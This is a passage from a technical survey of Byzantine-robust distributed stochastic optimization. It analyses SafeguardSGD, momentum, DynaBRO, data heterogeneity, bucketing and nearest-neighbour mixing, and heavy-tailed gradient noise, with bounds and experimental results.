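up to logarithms. One window is enough for this result.

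The longer window is needed for a stronger guarantee, that the model also reaches approximate local minima, where the surface doesn't curve downwards by more than about √ε in any direction. For this, the server adds Gaussian noise to every step. Two runs that start at a saddle point with the same added noise, except for opposite signs along the direction of steepest downward curvature, move apart exponentially. At least one of them therefore very probably travels far from the saddle, which it can only do if the loss falls. Since the two runs are equally likely, a single run makes this progress with probability at least 0.45 per window. Escaping takes longer than 1/(Lγ) rounds, so the server has to check for attackers over a longer period. The number of rounds also grows by a factor of d, the number of parameters, which is prohibitive for a model with billions of them. The guarantee does not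 exclude poor local minima.

### δ² instead of δ

Under bounded variance, the number of rounds momentum takes is proportional to δ + 1/n, ignoring the aggregation rule's constant c. The filter changes this to δ² + 1/n.

| Workers | Attackers | No attackers, 1/n | Filter, δ² + 1/n | Momentum, δ + 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

In both rows, the attackers double the number of rounds the filter needs and multiply the number momentum needs by six or eleven. In general, they at most double the filter's rounds as long as δ ≤ 1/√n.

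The difference comes from how far an honest vector can be from the mean. If that distance has a known bound V, the server can clip at V, and attackers cause a squared error of at most about δ²V². If only the variance is bounded, the best clipping radius is of order σ/√δ, and the squared error rises to order δσ². SafeguardSGD in effect applies the known radius to sums of gradients, where the radius grows only as √T.

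Alistarh and colleagues used a one-dimensional linear function to prove that δ² is the best possible dependence for convex losses under the stronger noise condition. They also asked whether weaker noise conditions make the problem provably harder. A variant of the earlier argument about rare reports shows that they do, even for a server that keeps the full history. Suppose the true gradient is constant, and every honest worker reports σ√(2T/δ) with probability δ/(2T) in each round and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, on average at most a fraction δ/2 of the workers ever send the large value, so at least half the time the attackers could have produced the same record while the true gradient was 0. The two possible gradients differ by σ√(δ/(2T)), so the squared error is of order δσ²/T rather than δ²σ²/T. A fixed bound V excludes this example, because the rare report grows with √T.

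The advantage in the table is less certain than it looks because the table compares bounds in V with bounds in σ. With 100 workers and ten attackers, 0.02V² is smaller than 0.11σ² only if V is below about 2.3σ. Including the logarithms also raises the factor in the proof of Allen-Zhu and colleagues from 0.02 to 0.32 for a run of 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 1%.

### Is bounded noise realistic?

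Alistarh and colleagues call the almost sure bound standard and say it simplifies their algorithm and analysis. Karimireddy and colleagues think it is unlikely to hold, because it excludes even Gaussian noise and because heavy-tailed gradients appear to be common in deep learning.

The sub-Gaussian version of the theorem covers Gaussian noise, whose length hardly varies in high dimensions. With equal variance in a million coordinates, the length stays within 1% of σ in practically every draw, so V ≈ σ is an excellent approximation. Heavy tails are a more serious objection because they make V much larger than σ. The server must then either tolerate large deviations from attackers or expel honest workers who drew unusual samples.

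### SafeguardSGD in experiments

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them attackers, and ten images per gradient. The two windows lasted one and six passes over the data, or 500 and 3,000 rounds. Training on the honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy, and the table shows the accuracy under attack. Krum's guarantee does not cover four attackers among ten workers, so its column shows results with three. Zeno ranks gradients by how much they would lower the loss on a small batch held by the server.

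| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 22.4% |
| Wrong labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Reversed gradients at 0.6 of their length | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 74.5% |

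Under the mean-shift attack, SafeguardSGD expelled all four attackers within 150 rounds. After 100 rounds, the sums of two honest workers were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while those of an honest worker and an attacker were at least 12.5 apart. In theory, honest sums should differ by about √2·10σ ≈ 14σ, and an attacker's sum should differ from an honest one by about 31σ, or 2.2 times as much, which is close to the observed ratio. Detection was much faster than the proof's thresholds would allow because the experiments used a tighter threshold, computed from the observed distances between workers.

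The last attack in the table was designed to stay just below that threshold, and the server caught none of the attackers. The average update was (6 − 4 × 0.6)/10 = 0.36 times the honest gradient, so training slowed but kept its direction. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the same attack lowered accuracy from 68% to 60%.

The other columns are weak baselines. With reversed gradients, a plain average of all ten workers reached 81.4%, better than every earlier rule in the table. The coordinate-wise median also did badly with wrong labels, an attack so mild that SafeguardSGD lost nothing by keeping the attackers. The median's low scores are therefore probably due largely to the tiny batches, which hurt medians even without attackers. None of the runs used worker momentum.

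Karimireddy and colleagues found a practical weakness in SafeguardSGD. The server expels a worker only after using its latest gradient, so every attacker can get one harmful gradient used before it is expelled. In their test, four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸, and the model could not recover after a single round. Centred clipping withstood the same attack. The convex algorithm's check on single gradients would prevent this attack, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention that one could add such a check. Karimireddy and colleagues also called permanently removing suspected workers high-risk, and objected that SafeguardSGD needed different thresholds for different attacks. The later version of the experiments sets these thresholds automatically.

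### When attackers change identity

A worker's history is informative only if the same party controlled the worker throughout. If an attacker switches to different machines, the histories count against workers that are honest again and in favor of those the attacker now controls. Memoryless rules avoid this problem but have an error floor. If the attackers can change in every round, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods applies to all algorithms.

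SafeguardSGD can handle occasional changes in which workers are Byzantine by readmitting all workers every T₁ rounds. The proof still works because it only needs the Byzantine workers to stay the same within each window. In the experiments, accuracy remained good under the mean-shift attack with a reset every six passes. If detection takes 150 rounds out of 3,000, the attackers are active 5% of the time. However, *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) points out that there is no reason to expect attackers to switch only when a window ends.

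Momentum has no fixed windows, but it is also vulnerable. A worker that was Byzantine for a short time keeps a corrupted average for about 1/w rounds after it becomes honest again. Attackers who rotate through the workers can therefore bias all the averages at once, even though most workers are honest in every round. In the momentum theorem, the memory length grows in proportion to √T, so a run contains about √T periods of that length. A few switches in each period are enough. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack of this kind that needs only on the order of √T switching rounds.

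Their own method, DynaBRO, averages over many samples within a round instead of over many rounds:

1. The server draws a random number J, which equals j with probability 2⁻ʲ.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current model.
3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to the workers' single gradients, to their averages over 2ᴶ⁻¹ gradients, and to their averages over 2ᴶ gradients. Call the results a₀, a₁ and a₂.
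4. It uses a₀ + 2ᴶ(a₂ − a₁) as its update. If 2ᴶ exceeds T, it uses a₀ alone.

The factor 2ᴶ cancels the probability 2⁻ʲ, so the intermediate terms of the expected update cancel, leaving the expected output for the largest allowed batch. For T = 10,000, the update has a bias as small as that of a batch of 8,192 gradients, although each worker computes about 20 per round on average. The variance stays large, but its contribution to the bound is multiplied by γ, so small steps keep that contribution small.

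DynaBRO converges under bounded variance no matter how often the set of Byzantine workers changes, as long as it changes only between rounds. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the bound assumes one gradient of variance σ² per worker between changes, and DynaBRO occasionally collects thousands.

Changes *within* a round are harder, because a few bad gradients can corrupt a worker's average and the factor 2ᴶ magnifies the error. The server therefore drops the correction when a₂ and a₁ are farther apart than honest noise would allow, a test that again requires the almost sure bound V. With K = 2κ + 1/n and s rounds in which identities change, the average squared gradient is then at most of order

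V√(LΔK/T) + V²Ks/T,

up to logarithms. The guarantee keeps its usual rate for s up to about √(T/K), and the error still vanishes as long as s grows more slowly than T. The constants are large, however. With 25 workers and 10,000 rounds, a single such round adds more than 2KV² to the bound. Dorfman and colleagues also give a version that replaces K with a multiple of δ² plus 1/n, which no analysis based on κ can achieve because κ is always at least of order δ.

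In the DynaBRO experiments on MNIST, eight of 17 workers reversed their gradients, and the server used a trimmed mean. A new random set of attackers took over at regular intervals. DynaBRO's accuracy hardly depended on the interval. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds, while momentum with β = 0.9 still worked when they changed every 20. This fits their memories of about 100 and 10 rounds, respectively. On CIFAR-10, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when few workers were Byzantine at a time, and much worse when attackers sometimes formed a majority. These runs left out the test for changes within a round, so they do not show how well that test works.

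In federated learning, only some devices take part in each round, so the set of attackers can change between rounds even if the same devices remain Byzantine throughout. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on attackers in the whole population does not ensure the same limit in each round. Suppose 20 of 100 devices are Byzantine. If the server picks ten at random, attackers make up at least half of them in 2.5% of rounds. If it picks 20, this happens in 0.06% of rounds. The paper also distinguishes between breaking the aggregation rule's assumption, which one such round does, and ruining the training run, which it need not do.

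Other recent work gives the server its own data. *Bant* (2025) lets the sets of honest and Byzantine workers change in every round and requires only one honest worker, but the server needs a small trial data set to test the updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) makes similar assumptions and uses only the updates that score best on the server's own loss function. The lower bound does not cover such methods, because the server no longer gets all its information from the workers. But the server's data must be good enough to judge an update. When attackers reversed their gradients, Zeno reached only 22.4% because it scored gradients on ten images, too few to show whether a gradient pointed the right way.

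## Workers whose data differ

The filter in SafeguardSGD treats a worker that keeps deviating in one direction as an attacker, but honest workers with different data can also do this. In the earlier example with 25 workers, the server expels any worker whose sum is more than 702V from the reference after 1,000 rounds. If an honest worker's true gradient always differs from the reference worker's by V in the same direction, its sum will be about 1,000V away by then, and the server will expel it.

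Suppose each honest worker i draws samples from its own distribution and so has its own loss fᵢ. Its stochastic gradients are still independent and have variance at most σ², but they are unbiased estimates of ∇fᵢ, not of a shared gradient. The server looks for a stationary point of f, now the average of the honest workers' losses.

### Two kinds of spread

The error of a κ-robust rule depends on the spread of the honest vectors. With plain stochastic gradients, the expected spread is at most

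σ² + (1/h) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖².

The first term is sampling noise, and the second comes from differences in the data. Worker momentum shrinks only the first, because each worker's running average settles near its own ∇fᵢ. If the noise contributes 1 and the data contribute 0.2, momentum with β = 0.9 lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.25. With β = 0.99 the total is 0.205, and neither more averaging over time nor larger batches can bring it below 0.2.

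### An attacker with an invented data set

Suppose the model is a single number x, and a worker with the data point a has the loss (x − a)²/2. One of three workers is an attacker, and the three report the gradients x, x − 1 and x − 2, without noise.

If the third worker is the attacker, the honest data points are 0 and 1, and the honest loss is smallest at x = 0.5. If the first worker is the attacker, the honest data points are 1 and 2, and the honest loss is smallest at x = 1.5. The server receives the same three numbers in every round in both cases. Any x it returns is at least 0.5 away from one of the two minima, so the squared gradient of the corresponding honest loss is at least 0.25.

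The attacker here follows the protocol but invents its data. There is no noise to average away and no change in behaviour for a filter to detect. This argument also applies to methods that track which worker sent which vector, which the lower bound for sampling noise did not rule out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version in their bucketing paper. For every algorithm, there are honest losses on which the expected squared gradient stays above a constant times δ times the mean squared difference between the honest gradients and their average, however long training runs.

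### Bounded heterogeneity

The simplest way to limit these differences is to assume a constant G such that, for every x,

(1/h) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G².

In the example, two honest workers with neighbouring data points have G² = 0.25.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even for least squares. Suppose the model predicts x times the input. One honest worker has an example with input 1 and target 0, so its loss is x²/2 and its gradient is x. The other has input 0 and target 1, so x does not affect its loss and its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is x/2, and the mean squared difference from it is x²/4, which grows without limit as x grows, so no constant G is large enough for every x.

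The more general condition, (G, B)-dissimilarity, lets the differences grow with the gradient:

(1/h) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖².

The squared average gradient in the least-squares example is also x²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. In general, G limits the disagreement at a stationary point, and B limits how fast the disagreement grows away from that point.

Allouah and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is always large enough if G² is twice the average squared length of the honest workers' gradients at the minimum. Here L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest loss, and μ is a constant for which ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*). The formula can give a larger B² than necessary. In the least-squares example, L_max = 1 and μ = 1/2, so it gives B² = 3, although 1 is enough.

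### Why an honest majority is no longer enough

A small change to the least-squares example shows how B helps an attacker. Suppose three workers have the losses (x − z)²/2, a constant, and (x + z)²/2. If the third worker is the attacker, the honest gradients are x − z and 0, which satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1, and the minimum is at z. If the first worker is the attacker, the minimum is at −z. The server cannot distinguish these cases, and z can be arbitrarily large. One attacker among three can therefore cause an unbounded error, even though both honest gradients are zero at the minimum.

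With n workers, let b of them pull towards z, b pull towards −z, and the other n − 2b have constant losses. The honest spread is then (n − 2b)/b times the squared average gradient, so the condition allows this example whenever B² ≥ (n − 2b)/b. That is the same as

b/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm has a meaningful guarantee when the fraction of Byzantine workers is 1/(2 + B²) or more. This limit is 1/2 for B = 0, 1/3 for B² = 1 and 1/4 for B² = 2.

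Below the limit, they proved that for every algorithm some problem has a squared gradient of at least

¼ · bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b).

Their construction is asymmetric, and a symmetric version removes the factor of ¼. Let p = b/(n − b) and q = 1 − p.

1. Let b workers have the loss (x − z)²/2, b workers (x + z)²/2, and the remaining n − 2b workers a shallow parabola cx²/2. Either of the two outer groups may be the attackers.
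2. At x = 0, the honest average gradient has length pz in both cases but points in opposite directions. At any other x, it is longer in one of the two cases.
3. At x = 0, the honest spread is pqz², so the (G, B) condition reads pqz² ≤ G² + B²p²z². If c = (q − B²p)/(q(1 + B²)), the condition is strictest at x = 0, and the largest z it allows turns the inequality into an equality.
4. Solving for the squared gradient gives p²z² = bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b).

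The table shows this bound for 17 workers, in units of G².

| Attackers among 17 workers | B² = 0 | B² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | No guarantee |
| 8 | 8.0 | No guarantee |

With four attackers and B² = 1, the squared gradient can stay at 0.8G² (0.2G² in the published bound). A fifth attacker roughly triples this. With six, there is no guarantee, even though 11 of the 17 workers are honest.

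Allouah and colleagues also observed an early breakdown in practice when they trained logistic regression on MNIST. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed as soon as attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The result fits the theory, but it does not show that every other method would have failed at the same point.

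### The floor that momentum leaves in place

If honest workers send exact gradients, the squared error of a κ-robust rule is at most κG² + κB²‖∇f‖². This is an absolute error plus a relative one, so the earlier bound for inexact gradients applies. With step size 1/L and κB² < 1, it gives

(1/T) Σ ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ (2LΔ/T + κG²)/(1 − κB²).

The floor is κG²/(1 − κB²). When κ has its smallest possible value, b/(n − 2b), the floor equals the lower bound derived above. With 17 workers, four attackers and B² = 1, κ is 4/9 and the floor is again 0.8G².

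Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reaches this smallest κ. Under the earlier upper bounds on κ for 17 workers and four attackers, Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean have no guarantee at B² = 1. The trimmed mean (κ ≤ 3.9) has a guarantee only when B² is below 0.26.

Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis to stochastic gradients. Up to constants, the floor is κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum and κG²/(1 − κB²) with it. (One displayed formula in their paper swaps G and B.) Both theorems require κB² to stay below a constant, so the rule has to be more accurate when the workers' gradients differ more in scale. Without momentum, this constant is close to 1 when the steps are small. They illustrated the dependence on κ and B² on a one-dimensional problem, using a rule that always made the largest error its κ allowed. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ narrowed the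 range of B² that training could tolerate.

They also proved that a worst-case κ-robust rule cannot avoid this floor, with or without momentum. Once the model has settled, each worker's momentum equals its current true gradient, so the server receives the same vectors either way. The earlier calculation for a rule that always errs by the full amount allowed then applies with G² in place of σ², and the squared gradient settles at exactly κG²/(1 − κB²). Other rules may do better, but no method can go below the bound in the table.

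More elaborate methods, such as the double momentum of Li and colleagues, also have an error floor. In the bound given by *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, a longer memory shrinks the noise terms but not the attack term that comes from differences in the workers' data. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) analyses a server that normalises the combined momentum, under a weaker smoothness condition. The gradient norm falls as K^(−1/4) over K rounds, but only to a floor that depends on the aggregation rule and the heterogeneity of the data.

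The floor disappears if G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum with a robust rule then converges, provided B² < 1/(60cδ). They argue that G = 0 is realistic for overparameterised models, which can fit every worker's data at once. But like Krum's noise condition, G = 0 must also hold at saddle points and poor local minima, and a model that can fit all the data may not satisfy it there. The requirement on B is also strict. For c = 1 and 20% attackers, B² must be below 1/12, whereas the breakdown point would allow any value below 3.

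### When larger batches reduce B

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives G and B for regression instead of assuming them. In its linear model, worker i's targets follow its own parameters θᵢ plus noise, and all workers' inputs have the same covariance, scaled to the identity matrix. The expected gradient at θ is then 2(θ − θᵢ). The difference between two workers' expected gradients does not depend on θ, so B = 0 for these gradients.

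In this model, B comes only from finite batches. Two workers' samples have slightly different covariances, and the effect grows with distance from the solution. When each worker draws τ fresh samples per round, B² is proportional to 1/τ. Large enough batches therefore satisfy κB² < 1 for any fixed κ, so the server can tolerate any fraction of attackers below one half for which its rule has a finite κ. Larger batches do not remove the part of the floor that comes from differences among the θᵢ.

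This result depends on the shared covariance. In the least-squares example of Allouah and colleagues, one worker's input is 1 and the other's is 0, so B stays at 1 no matter how many such examples each worker draws. Gaucher and colleagues bound B² by the differences between the workers' Hessians, which for linear regression means the differences between their input covariances.

### Mixing workers before aggregation

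When workers' data differ, medians and Krum make much larger errors than the lower bounds require. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated these errors with the *mimic* attack, in which every attacker copies the same honest worker. Each message is an honest gradient, so no outlier test can reject it, but the copied worker's data count several times. Suppose seven of 13 honest workers report 1, six report −1, and four attackers copy a worker that reports 1. The honest average is 0.08, but the median of all 17 reports is 1.

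They tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them attackers. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest workers, so each honest worker had images of only a few digits. The table shows the accuracy of each rule with and without bucketing, which averages random groups of vectors, here pairs, before applying the rule.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|
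| Average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |

When the workers' data had the same distribution, every rule exceeded 90% under this attack. Bucketing helps because it averages vectors from different workers, which brings them closer together, whereas momentum averages each worker's vectors only with that worker's earlier ones. The plain average does well because copies of an honest vector cannot move it far, but it would still fail against a single very long vector.

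Nearest-neighbour mixing also averages across workers, replacing each vector with the average of the n − b vectors closest to it. In the example with 17 workers, mixing turns each 1 into 0.69 and each −1 into 0.08, so the median falls from 1 to 0.69. The proof that mixing helps has four steps and uses V, the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their average ḡ_H.

1. The n − b vectors nearest to an honest gᵢ omit at most b honest vectors and include an equal number of attackers' vectors instead.
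2. Each of those attackers' vectors is at least as close to gᵢ as every omitted honest one. The mixed vector therefore differs from ḡ_H by at most 2/(n − b) times the sum of the distances from gᵢ to the omitted honest vectors.
3. Squaring this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and averaging over the honest workers shows that their mixed vectors lie within 8bV/(n − b) of ḡ_H in mean square.
4. Applying a κ-robust rule to the mixed vectors multiplies this by at most κ + 1.

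This gives the coefficient stated earlier, 8b(κ + 1)/(n − b). It is smaller than κ only if δ < κ/(8 + 9κ), a threshold that is always below 1/9, or about 11% of workers.

In experiments, mixing helped well beyond that range. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST using worker momentum, with the digits divided very unevenly among the workers. Four of the 17 workers (24%) were attackers. They ran five attacks, including mimic, mean-shift and reversal. The table shows each method's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy.

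| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Bucketing did poorly here because pairing 17 vectors leaves only nine averages. Four attackers can corrupt four of them, the most that a median can withstand. Removing the four highest and four lowest of nine values also leaves only the median, which explains the two identical results. The bucketing figures varied by 11 to 21 points between runs, so their order means little, but the advantage of mixing is much larger than its own variation of 3 to 9 points.

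Mixing lowered accuracy under the mean-shift attack, where the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% after mixing. All these figures are the best accuracy at any point in a run, which overstates every method's performance.

### How fast training can approach the floor

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separated the floor from the time needed to approach it. They consider methods in which the server relies on a κ-robust rule and the workers send weighted sums of their past gradients, and they assume B = 0. For the worst such rule, the squared gradient has a floor of order κG². To bring the gradient norm within ε of its floor, each honest worker needs a number of samples of order

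LΔκσ²/ε⁴ + LΔσ²/(hε⁴) + LΔ/ε².

The last two terms are those of ordinary SGD with h workers. The first term comes from the aggregation rule. Its proof uses the same hard function as the lower bound without attackers, where the algorithm has to discover about LΔ/ε² coordinates one after another. Suppose the gradient in the next coordinate is about ε. If each worker averages k samples, the honest vectors have variance σ²/k, and a κ-robust rule may return 0 as long as ε² ≤ κσ²/k. Each worker therefore needs about κσ²/ε² samples per coordinate. Adding workers does not help, because the error κ allows depends on the spread of the honest vectors, not their number.

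G does not appear in this sample count. Differences in the data determine how small the gradient can become, while sampling noise and κ determine how long that takes. With 17 workers, four of them attackers, κ is at least 0.44 and 1/h is 0.077, so the two noise terms add up to at least about 6.8 times the noise term for the 13 honest workers alone.

Earlier guarantees for momentum with bucketing or mixing nearly matched this bound but contained an additional term. Shi and colleagues removed that term, up to logarithmic factors, with a method that solves a series of strongly convex subproblems. It solves each one using large batches and Nesterov's acceleration, which evaluates gradients at a point slightly ahead of the current model. The lower bound assumes the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule could still be faster.

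For B > 0, the optimal speed is less clear. The bound for exact gradients also divides the term 2LΔ/T by 1 − κB². With 17 workers, four attackers, B² = 1 and the smallest possible κ, training would take 1.8 times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues observed such a slowdown in experiments but left open whether every robust method must slow down this way.

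## Noise with infinite or growing variance

The rates so far assume that a single σ² bounds the noise variance at every point the model might reach. Ordinary linear regression violates this assumption, and heavy-tailed noise can violate it even at a single point.

### Variance that grows with distance

Suppose each example has d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and collected in a vector a. Its target is ⟨a, x*⟩ plus an error of variance 1, where x* holds the true parameters, and the loss is half the squared prediction error. Write z = x − x*. The true gradient is z, and the stochastic gradient from one example has variance

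(d + 1)‖z‖² + d.

No constant σ² bounds this variance for every x unless a constraint keeps the model in a bounded region. However, the variance satisfies the relaxed condition in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, which requires it to be at most M + M_V‖∇f(x)‖², with M = d and M_V = d + 1. Without attackers, SGD then converges at its usual rate if the step size is small enough. With 1,000 features, 25 workers and one example per gradient, the step size must be below about 1/41.

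With attackers, the growing variance can make training diverge. If each worker averages 50 examples, the noise is nearly normal and its variance is about 20‖z‖² far from the solution. Five attackers among 25 workers can then move the median by 0.31 standard deviations in each coordinate, for a total shift of about 1.4‖z‖. If z is spread evenly over the coordinates, this is enough to reverse the update in every coordinate. The attackers can push the model outwards forever because the noise grows as fast as the gradient, whereas under bounded variance the attack would stop working once the gradient was large enough.

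For a κ-robust rule, the growing part of the variance adds κM_V to the relative error, and the guarantee holds only if κM_V < 1. Even with κ = 1/3, the smallest possible value for these workers, each worker has to average at least 334 examples.

The variance can also grow where the gradient does not. Let the loss of an example be x²/2 or −x²/2 with equal probability. The average loss is zero everywhere, but the stochastic gradient is x or −x, with variance x². A weaker condition covers this case by letting the variance grow with the distance from a reference point, such as the start x₀:

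E‖ξ‖² ≤ σ² + C²‖x − x₀‖².

Plain SGD still converges under this condition, but the guaranteed rate is slower. In T steps the model can move a squared distance of about 2γTΔ, so the noise term in the bound can reach the order of Lγ · C²γTΔ. Balancing this term against Δ/(γT) gives a step size proportional to T^(−2/3), and the average squared gradient falls as T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reducing the average 100-fold takes a million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times under bounded variance. Krum's original convergence conditions also allowed this kind of growth.

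### The evidence for heavy tails

Noise has heavy tails when very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the extreme case its variance is infinite, and only the bounded p-th moment condition holds, for some p between 1 and 2.

The claim that neural networks have such noise comes mainly from two papers. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban fitted α-stable distributions to the noise. These distributions are normal at α = 2 and have infinite variance for α < 2. For fully connected and convolutional networks on small image data sets, they estimated α to be well below 2. In *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2020), Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues looked at the lengths of the noise vectors instead. They found heavy tails for the language model BERT but nearly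 normal noise for the image network ResNet-50.

In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020), Xie, Sato and Sugiyama objected that the first method pooled the coordinates of a single gradient, whereas the theory concerns how one gradient varies from batch to batch. When they varied the batch, the noise looked close to Gaussian.

Pooling noise values across coordinates can produce heavy tails even when no single coordinate has them. Suppose the noise in every coordinate is normal, with standard deviation 1 in 99% of the coordinates and 100 in the rest. The kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is 3 for each coordinate but about 294 for the pooled values.

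Even with the right samples, infinite variance is hard to tell from a large finite one. The density x⁻³ on x ≥ 1, mirrored for negative x, has infinite variance, but the variance computed from N samples grows only like ln N, from roughly 7 with a thousand samples to 14 with a million. Enlarging the batches is a more direct test. With 100 times as many examples per batch, the typical noise should fall tenfold if the variance is finite, but only about 4.6-fold if the tails correspond to p = 1.5.

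Recent papers state the claim more firmly than this record supports. Lee, Zaheer and Li (2025), in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, cite earlier studies that they say have "consistently demonstrated" heavy tails in attention-based models. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, point to sudden collapses in accuracy when they trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum and plain averaging. A robust rule prevented the collapses, even without attackers. With Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing, they also found that accuracy was 56.5% under light-tailed noise and 46.9% under heavy-tailed noise. These results show that large outliers harm training, but noise with a large finite variance could have the same effect.

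Gradients computed from a finite data set have finite variance at any given point, so infinite variance is best treated as a model of noise whose σ² is too large for the usual bounds to be useful.

### Clipping and normalising without attackers

Clipping shortens every stochastic gradient that is longer than a radius λ:

clip(g, λ) = min{1, λ/‖g‖} · g.

Suppose E‖g‖ᵖ ≤ Aᵖ for some constant A. The gradient clipped at norm λ then has a finite second moment of at most Aᵖλ^(2−p) and a bias of at most Aᵖ/λ^(p−1). With p = 1.5 and λ = 100A, the second moment is at most 10A² and the bias at most 0.1A.

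The step size γ multiplies the effect of the variance but not that of the bias. The clipping radius should therefore grow as γ shrinks, and a radius of about A(Lγ)^(−1/p) makes the two effects equal. With a fixed radius, the bias does not shrink, and Lee and colleagues note that SGD may then never converge. In their method, machines take several clipped steps between synchronisations, and the radius grows during training.

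Normalising uses only the direction of the update. If the server moves by −γm/‖m‖, smoothness gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γ‖∇f(xₜ)‖ + 2γ‖m − ∇f(xₜ)‖ + Lγ²/2.

The error ‖m − ∇f‖ appears here without a square, so its expectation is finite even when the variance is infinite. But that expectation still has to become small, and normalising single gradients does not make it small. With the earlier skewed noise (+1.5 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6) and a true gradient of 0.1, the stochastic gradient is 1.6 or −0.9. Its direction averages −0.2, so the model moves uphill on average.

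Normalised methods therefore average gradients before normalising, over a batch or with momentum. Averaging k independent gradients reduces the expected error by a factor of order k^(1−1/p). With p = 1.5, a thousand gradients reduce it about tenfold, compared with 32-fold under bounded variance. Extra machines help less for the same reason. Yu et al. (2026), in *Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved a speed-up of n^(1−1/p) for n honest machines without a server, which is about 2.5 for 16 machines with p = 1.5. *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (2026) extends such guarantees to messages that also arrive with heavy-tailed errors.

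In methods that correct old gradients, the corrections can have heavy tails too. *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) therefore clips both the new gradient and the correction. Sadiev (2026), in *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps*, reports that clipping both gives reliable single runs without large batches.

### How far plain SGD gets

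Fatkhullin and colleagues also determined plain SGD's convergence rate under infinite variance, using the p-th power of the gradient norm instead of its square. On L-smooth losses, SGD needs on the order of 1/ε^(2p/(p−1)) samples to reach a gradient of norm ε. Clipping and suitable normalised methods need on the order of 1/ε^((3p−2)/(p−1)), which is optimal.

| p | Exponent for plain SGD | Exponent with clipping | Extra samples to halve the gradient, plain SGD | Extra samples to halve the gradient, clipping |
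|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 1.8 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| 1.5 | 6 | 5 | 64-fold | 32-fold |
| 1.2 | 12 | 8 | 4,096-fold | 256-fold |

The lower bound for plain SGD holds for every non-increasing step-size schedule fixed in advance. In its construction, the model starts on a flat stretch next to a barrier, and a long slope with a constant gradient lies beyond it. One rare, enormous noise value carries the model over the barrier, and the model stays on the slope for the rest of the run. Clipping prevents this by limiting each step to a length of at most γλ.

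Rare events of this kind also make individual runs unreliable. The number of samples plain SGD needs to succeed with probability 1 − Λ grows at least in proportion to Λ^(−1/(p−1)), which is 10,000 for p = 1.5 and Λ = 0.01. For normalised methods, the number grows only logarithmically.

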